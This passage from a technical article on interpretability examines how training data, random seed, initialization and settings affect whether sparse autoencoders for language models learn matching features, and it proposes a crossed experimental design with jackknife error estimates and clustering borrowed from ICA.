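On general text, the original SAE explained 0.719 of the variance, and adding features for a new domain barely changed this. Fine-tuning gave the best results on the new domain but made the SAE much worse at general text, even though it used 66 to 95 active features on that text instead of 50. The fine-tuned SAE started from the original's trained features, so different random starting weights can't explain this loss. More training on a narrow domain evidently overwrote something the SAE needed to reconstruct general text.

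The added features mostly pointed away from those of the original SAE. For a new feature that responded to hydrogen in chemistry, the closest original feature was about personal relationships. This is good evidence that the original dictionary lacked these features, but not that dictionaries trained on two datasets typically differ this much. The second SAE learns only from the first one's errors, which leave out anything the first SAE already reconstructs. An SAE trained from scratch on chemistry would also need features for grammar and punctuation, and many of those might match features in the original.

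### How dictionaries can reconstruct the same text with different features

A reconstruction is a sum of features, and explained variance depends only on how close that sum is to the original vector. Because a match rate depends on the individual features, it can be low for several reasons even when explained variance is high.

The simplest is that a few common features do most of the work. Suppose that a dataset has 10,000 features that are perpendicular and equally strong when active, and that the $r$-th most common appears in proportion to $1/r$. The 1,000 most common then account for

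$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{1000} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{10000} 1/r} \approx \frac{7.49}{9.79} \approx 76\%$$

of the total squared length of the activation vectors. A dictionary from another dataset that shared only these 1,000 features could reconstruct about three quarters of the data by this measure, with a match rate of 10 percent. The missing 9,000 features would each have a small effect on the average, although any one of them could matter a great deal to someone studying the concept it represents. The refusal direction is such a case, since the web-trained SAE lacked a good feature for it while scoring only about six points lower on chat text overall.

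An SAE can also replace one missing feature with several others, like the four features with similarities of 0.5 in the earlier example of a shared subspace. Together they can reproduce the missing direction, although none of them counts as a match. This requires more active features, which may be why both of Kissane and colleagues' SAEs used more features on unfamiliar text. A TopK SAE can't activate more features, so its reconstruction error would be larger instead.

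Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same direction from different features. For example, one dictionary might contain the features $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$, and another $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$. Each pair sums to $(1.2, 0, 0)$, so either can reconstruct any positive multiple of $(1, 0, 0)$ exactly. But each feature in one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with each feature in the other.

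*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports this happening in real language models. Some models produce a few extremely large activation values, which put most of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds built this direction from different sets of features. In the GPT-2 SAEs, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose individual removal most harmed the model's predictions had no match in another run.

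A dominant direction also makes explained variance misleading. If that direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the unexplained share of the total. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this factor was about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan varied only the seed, but the same arithmetic applies to SAEs trained on different texts. If a model has such a direction on both texts, two SAEs could get nearly perfect scores on each other's data just by reconstructing it.

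Removing the dominant direction before training made the most important features much more reproducible, with 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 matching in the affected models. But across the whole dictionary, still only 44 to 68 percent of features matched between seeds. The features that reconstructed the dominant direction were only about 1 percent of live features, so they can explain a misleadingly high reconstruction score but not why so many other features lack a match.

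## Separating the effect of data from the effects of seed and settings

Peng and colleagues had no baseline comparing dictionaries trained on the same data at the width they used, so their match rates don't show how much of the disagreement came from differences in the training text. To find out, we have to vary the text, the seed and the settings separately and compare the results.

### Changing one factor at a time

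In 2025, a researcher at University College London did this with 73 SAEs for GPT-2 small. The reference was a TopK SAE for layer 8 with $k = 16$, trained on OpenWebText (a collection of web pages) with seed 49. Most of the others differed from it in dataset, seed, architecture, sparsity level or width. The researcher compared decoder vectors using a fixed threshold and the maximum rule, which lets several features share a neighbor.

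These are the match rates between datasets:

| Datasets | Match rate |
|---|---|
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6.21% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11.48% |
| TinyStories and OpenWebText | 15.45% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.56% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29.48% |

TinyStories consists of simple children's stories written by language models, while RedPajama, like the Pile, is a broad collection of text. All three pairs with TinyStories have lower match rates than the other two, as we would expect if SAEs learn what is common in their training text.

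The researcher measured the other factors on OpenWebText and again on TinyStories:

| What differed | OpenWebText | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, at width 12,288 | 54.85% | 55.65% |
| Seed, at width 6,144 | 65.90% | 71.37% |
| Seed, at width 3,072 | 83.46% | 71.37% |
| TopK or BatchTopK | 53.94% | 42.80% |
| TopK or JumpReLU | 56.56% | 42.80% |
| BatchTopK or JumpReLU | 60.20% | 45.36% |
| $k = 16$ or $32$ | 54.95% | 49.60% |
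| $k = 32$ or $64$ | 55.51% | 42.96% |
| $k = 16$ or $64$ | 42.83% | 33.06% |
| Width: features of 3,072 found in 12,288 | 89.22% | 78.16% |
| Width: features of 12,288 found in 3,072 | 25.56% | 22.27% |

(Two of the TinyStories figures, 71.37 and 42.80, appear twice, which may be a copying error.)

Between dictionaries of equal width, every change of dataset lowered the match rate more than any change of seed, architecture or sparsity level. The researcher concluded that the dataset influences the dictionary most.

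That conclusion holds for these particular changes. Whether data matters more than sparsity in general depends on how much each one changes, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. Changing $k$ from 16 to 17 would probably matter much less than changing it from 16 to 64, and two random halves of OpenWebText would differ much less than OpenWebText and TinyStories do.

The last two rows show the effect of letting features share a neighbor. On OpenWebText, 25.56 percent of the larger dictionary's 12,288 features, or 3,141, had a match in the smaller dictionary, which has only 3,072 features. Only 2,741 features in the smaller dictionary had a match in the larger one, so one-to-one matching could have kept no more pairs than that. Sharing probably inflates the figures much less for dictionaries of equal width, since other researchers found that the pairing rule made little difference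 there. The researcher also expected sharing to make the figures slightly too high.

The researcher tested how well these SAEs reconstruct activations on text from datasets they weren't trained on. Explained variance was close to 1 on 10,000 sequences per dataset, which the researcher took to mean that the features still combine in consistent ways across datasets, even when they don't match one to one. That may be true, but explained variance is weak evidence for it, because an SAE can score well just by reconstructing the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2's activations.

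### Dividing by the same-data baseline

To see how much agreement is lost when the text changes, we can compare the match rate between two datasets with the match rate between two seeds on each dataset. The GPT-2 experiment allows this for only one pair, OpenWebText and TinyStories, because it has just one seed for the Pile and one for RedPajama. Dividing the match rate between the datasets by the geometric mean of the two baselines gives

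$$\frac{15.45}{\sqrt{54.85 \times 55.65}} \approx 0.28$$

So agreement between the two dictionaries is about 28 percent of what we would expect if changing the text lowered it no more than changing the seed does. This ratio is an illustration, not a standard statistic, but a simple model shows when it would have a clear meaning.

Suppose that an SAE trained on the first text picks $m$ features at random from a pool of $N_1$, an SAE trained on the second text picks $m$ from a pool of $N_2$, and the pools have $S$ features in common. A feature from one run on the first text then has a probability of $m/N_1$ of appearing in another run on the same text. To appear in a run on the second text, it must be in both pools, which has a probability of $S/N_1$, and the second run must pick it, which has a probability of $m/N_2$. The ratio is therefore

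$$\frac{m S / (N_1 N_2)}{\sqrt{(m/N_1)(m/N_2)}} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{N_1 N_2}}$$

In this model, the ratio measures how much the pools overlap and doesn't depend on the width. With $m = 12{,}288$, the measured rates would imply pools of about 22,400 and 22,100 features, with about 6,200 in common.

In real SAEs, some features reappear in nearly every run and others in almost none, so the ratio depends on which features the second text lacks. Suppose that half of a dictionary's features reappear in every run on the same text and the other half in 10 percent of runs, which gives a baseline of 55 percent. Suppose also that the second text has the same baseline but lacks half of the dictionary's features. If it lacks the unstable half, the match rate falls only to 50 percent and the ratio is 0.91. If it lacks the stable half, the match rate falls to 5 percent and the ratio is 0.09.

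### Shared starting weights

The ratio also has a problem specific to this experiment. The SAEs in each baseline pair had different seeds, but those in each pair trained on different datasets probably shared a seed. The settings table lists only seed 49 for the Pile and RedPajama SAEs, so that pair certainly shared one. OpenWebText and TinyStories each had SAEs with seeds 42 and 49, but that pair almost certainly shared a seed too, because 49 was the default and the experiment changed one factor at a time.

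Two SAEs with the same seed and shape normally start from the same weights, so feature 5 begins with the same decoder vector in both. This can raise their agreement because the starting weights influence which of several equally good dictionaries training produces. The trained vectors can also keep part of their starting direction.

To see how much a leftover starting direction can matter, suppose that a trained decoder vector is

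$$d = \alpha u + \sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}\; w$$

where $u$ is its starting direction and $w$ is a perpendicular direction that it learned. Suppose that two features have learned directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and that $\alpha = 0.5$ in both. If they started from the same $u$, their similarity is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.70$. If their starting directions were perpendicular to each other and to both learned directions, it is only $0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.45$. The same learning would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7 in one case and fall well short in the other.

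This is why Paulo and Belrose were wary of the feature matches found in Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all share a seed.

Even if nobody recorded the seeds, we can check whether two SAEs started from the same weights by matching their features one to one and counting the pairs in which both features have the same index. If the starting weights were unrelated, each of the $m$ features has a $1/m$ chance of being paired with the feature at its own index, so we expect one such pair at any width. If hundreds of pairs have the same index, the SAEs almost certainly started from the same weights.

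In the GPT-2 experiment, a shared seed would have made the datasets look more alike than they should. With different seeds, the match rate between OpenWebText and TinyStories would probably have been below 15.45 percent and the ratio below 0.28. The shared seed therefore can't explain why SAEs trained on different datasets agreed so little.

Overlap between the datasets would also have raised agreement. The researcher left out the comparison of OpenWebText with the Pile because the Pile contains OpenWebText. But the Pile and RedPajama also overlap, since both draw on Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv. This may be one reason that pair had the highest match rate.

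The comparisons of architectures and sparsity levels probably shared seed 49 as well. On OpenWebText, changing $k$ from 16 to 32 gave almost the same match rate as changing the seed (54.95 and 54.85 percent). SAEs that differed in both $k$ and seed would probably have agreed less.

### Initialization and data order

The effect of shared starting weights should fade as training moves the features away from them. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, provides evidence on how long this takes. Li trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and $k = 32$ on Pythia-70M. Six runs differed in both starting weights and data order. Two further runs had the same starting weights as each other and differed only in data order.

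Li counted a feature as matched if its nearest neighbor in the other run had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9. After about 200 million training activations, the two runs with the same starting weights shared 30.0 percent of their features at layer 3. Runs with different starting weights shared 19.8 percent on average.

Runs with the same starting weights began identical and drifted apart during training, while runs with different starting weights became more alike. Shared starting weights therefore inflate agreement most in short runs.

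The GPT-2 SAEs may not have trained long enough for this effect to fade. The researcher noted that the dictionaries after 100 million and 400 million tokens matched each other at a rate of only about 0.7, although the loss had hardly changed. The researcher didn't have the budget to train to convergence.

Li's results also show that data order matters on its own, even when the reordering is mild. All runs used the same text in the same order, and their data order differed only through shuffling within blocks of about a million activations. Yet among runs with the same starting weights, 70 percent of features ended without a match at the strict threshold of 0.9.

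However, we can't tell from these results how much of the usual difference between seeds comes from data order. Only one pair of runs isolates data order, and no runs had the same order but different starting weights. Paulo and Belrose did train SAEs that way, but for a different model and with different settings, so we can't simply combine the two experiments.

Li also compared attribution graphs, which record how strongly each feature at one layer affects each feature at the next. Li tried to rebuild one run's graph from another's by replacing each feature with its one-to-one partner. On a scale where 1 means a perfect reconstruction, the score was 0.35 for runs with the same starting weights and 0.22 for runs with different ones. When Li replaced each feature with a combination of features, the scores rose to 0.64 and 0.57, so shared starting weights made less difference. This fits the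 finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that features without a match can still span similar subspaces in different runs.

The experiment also suggests that one pair of seeds can give a fairly precise estimate, because the average one-to-one score for each of the six runs was between 0.220 and 0.222. If match rates vary as little as these scores, using only one pair of seeds is a minor weakness of the GPT-2 experiment, and the shared seed and missing baselines matter more.

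### The same change of seed can matter more on some texts

In the GPT-2 experiment, the seed baselines for OpenWebText and TinyStories were almost equal at width 12,288, but seed baselines can differ between datasets. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) measured agreement between two seeds on several kinds of text. They suspected that SAEs become unstable when their training text is unlike anything the language model has learned to handle, so they had the model generate its own text, starting from only the token that marks the beginning of a text.

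They compared this text with three collections of instructions and answers (FLAN, Open-Instruct and Alpaca), using Pythia models that had no training in following instructions. The table shows the share of features with a one-to-one match above 0.7 between two seeds:

| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Text from the other Pythia model | 68.9% | 22.9% |
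| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

For Pythia 2.8B, the match rate between seeds was more than twice as high on the model's own text as on FLAN. For Pythia 1.4B, only FLAN had a clearly different match rate. The effect of changing the seed therefore depends on both the text and the model.

The conclusion can depend on which baseline we use. Suppose that two SAEs for Pythia 2.8B, one trained on the model's own text and one on FLAN, shared 12 percent of their features. That is 41 percent of the baseline for the model's own text but 94 percent of the baseline for FLAN. We would conclude that the text matters a great deal if we had measured only the first baseline, and that it hardly matters if we had measured only the second. Dividing by the geometric mean of the two baselines gives 0.62, but reporting only that figure would hide how much the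 baselines differ.

Cho and colleagues found that self-generated text had no advantage over ordinary web text. In all five models they tested (GPT-2, Gemma 2B and three Llama models), agreement between seeds was 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points lower on the model's own text than on the Pile. It was also lower than on FineWeb, another collection of web pages, for every model except GPT-2. They concluded that web text is varied enough to cover what these models can do.

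Variety might also explain the results for instructions. Instruction datasets often repeat the same formats, so they may contain fewer combinations of features and provide less information for separating them. But the two Pythia models probably generated about equally varied text, and each model's SAEs still agreed more on its own text, which supports the original idea that text should suit the model. The evidence for either explanation is limited because there were only two seeds per text, and the small differences could be due to chance.

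The 73-SAE experiment had no seed baseline for the Pile, but Cho and colleagues found that two GPT-2 SAEs trained on the Pile with different seeds shared 54 percent of their features. If the missing baseline was similar, the 29 percent match rate between the Pile and RedPajama SAEs was well below it, even though those two SAEs had the same seed.

### A crossed design

A better experiment would be to train an SAE for every combination of dataset and seed. For example, we could take two corpora (collections of text), draw two samples from each with no text in common, and train an SAE on each of the four samples with each of five seeds. This requires 20 SAEs, far fewer than the 73 in the GPT-2 experiment. The seed should set only the starting weights, and a separate number should control the shuffling of the training text.

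The two samples make the comparison fair. SAEs from different corpora are always trained on different passages, so the SAEs we compare within a corpus should be too. Otherwise, part of the apparent effect of the corpus could come from the choice of passages.

There are four kinds of comparison. The match rates here are invented:

| Corpus | Seed | Number of pairs | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 10 | 70% |
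| Same | Different | 40 | 60% |
| Different | Same | 20 | 40% |
| Different | Different | 80 | 25% |

The effect of the corpus is the difference between the two rows where the seeds differ, or 60 − 25 = 35 percentage points. The GPT-2 experiment in effect compared the second row with the third. That comparison would give only 20 points here, because the shared seed raises the match rate between corpora.

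The table also shows that sharing a seed raises agreement by 10 points within a corpus and by 15 points between corpora. Because these effects differ, we can't correct for a shared seed by subtracting the same amount from every comparison.

Another 40 pairs share a sample but have different seeds. If their match rate is, say, 63 percent, using new passages from the same corpus lowers the rate by only 3 points. We should also report the match rates for each corpus separately, since the results for Pythia 2.8B show that the baselines can differ greatly.

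Cho and colleagues already have most of what such an experiment needs. They trained SAEs with the same two seeds on each dataset but reported only comparisons between seeds on the same dataset. Comparing their SAEs across datasets would give both missing rates, though with only two seeds and without separate samples from each corpus.

#### Equal amounts of data

All the SAEs should train for the same number of steps and on the same number of distinct activation vectors. Otherwise, a small dataset could produce an unusual dictionary just because it is small, as the results in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* suggest.

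If one corpus is much smaller than the other, it is better to cut the larger one down to the same size than to repeat the smaller one. Li trained some SAEs on only 12,288 vectors, repeated about 2,700 times. At width 16,384, dictionaries from different seeds shared 0.004 percent of their features, compared with 19.8 percent in the main experiment. The main runs trained about six times as long, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

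#### Fixed or tuned settings

The simplest choice is to use the same width, $k$, learning rate and architecture for every SAE. But the same $k$ may suit one corpus better than another. For example, activations on technical documents might need more active features than activations on children's stories, and an SAE whose $k$ is too small will mix features together.

We could instead tune $k$ for each corpus by the same rule, such as choosing the smallest value at which the SAE explains 85 percent of the variance. If this gives 16 for one corpus and 32 for the other, the dictionaries will differ partly because of $k$. In the GPT-2 experiment, changing only $k$ from 16 to 32 gave match rates of about 50 to 55 percent. Training SAEs with both values of $k$ on each corpus would show how much of the difference comes from $k$.

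#### Uncertainty over runs

The 35-point effect in the example is estimated from 120 pairs, but these come from only 20 runs and five seeds. Pairs that share a run are not independent, so we should base the margin of error on the number of runs rather than the number of pairs.

One way is to leave out one seed at a time, along with all four of its SAEs, and recalculate the effect. With $n$ seeds, this gives $n$ estimates $\hat{\theta}_{(i)}$ with average $\bar{\theta}$. The jackknife standard error is

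$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\hat{\theta}_{(i)} - \bar{\theta}\right)^2}$$

If the five estimates are 33, 34, 35, 36 and 37 points, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 10}$, or about 2.8 points. The estimates are close together because any two of them share three seeds. The factor $(n-1)/n$ corrects for this, and is much larger than the usual factor for an average.

This margin accounts for the choice of seeds but not the choice of corpora. With one medical corpus and one legal corpus, we could estimate how much those two collections differ, but not how much medical and legal text differ in general. To estimate the general difference, we would need several corpora of each kind, and the uncertainty would depend mainly on the number of corpora.

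### An earlier solution from signal processing

Researchers who used independent component analysis (ICA) faced a similar problem more than 20 years ago. ICA separates mixed signals, such as recordings of brain activity, into components that are as statistically independent as possible. In *ICASSO*, Himberg and Hyvärinen gave two main reasons a component might be unreliable: the data are a finite sample, which causes statistical errors, and the algorithm may settle on different solutions from different starting points. For SAEs, these correspond to the effects of the sample and the seed.

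The Icasso software runs ICA many times and looks for components that recur. In the later implementation documented in stabilized-ica's *Icasso algorithm*, each run starts from a different point and can also use a different bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the original data. The program then pools the components from all the runs and clusters them by absolute correlation. According to the *Icasso documentation*, a compact cluster forms when similar components appear repeatedly despite the randomization.

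Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito (2004), in *Validating the independent components of neuroimaging time-series via clustering and visualization*, applied the method to two kinds of brain recording. The components they expected to find were reliable. They also found reliable components that were hard to interpret, which gave researchers a reason to look for technical or physical causes.

Varying the starting point and the sample together shows whether a component survives both changes. If it doesn't, we also need runs that vary only one of them to tell which change eliminated it. Bootstrap samples also overlap. A bootstrap sample as large as the original dataset contains about 63 percent of the original items, so two such samples share many items. SAE researchers usually have enough text to draw samples that don't overlap, which is a stricter test.

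Clustering could add information about individual features to the crossed design, since match rates compare whole dictionaries. Suppose we train SAEs on two corpora with five seeds each and group similar features from all ten runs. A cluster with a feature from every run is stable across both corpora and seeds. A cluster with features from all five runs on one corpus and none on the other probably depends on the text. A cluster with features from three runs on one corpus and two on the other is unstable, but with no sign that the text is responsible.

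Some clusters would look specific to a corpus by chance. If a feature appears in five of the ten runs and the corpus makes no difference, the probability that all five runs come from the first corpus is 1 in 252. Among 16,384 such features, we would expect about 65 to show this pattern. More seeds would make this rarer. With ten seeds per corpus, a feature found in ten of the twenty runs would have about a 1 in 185,000 chance of appearing only in runs on the first corpus.

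Applying Icasso directly to SAEs would be difficult. Ten dictionaries of width 16,384 contain 163,840 features, which form about 13 billion pairs. Icasso also usually groups components into as many clusters as one run has components. That makes sense if every run finds roughly the same components, but different SAE runs can find different features, so the number of clusters would have to be larger than the width. A similarity threshold could determine the number of clusters instead, and features that appear in only one run could form their own clusters.
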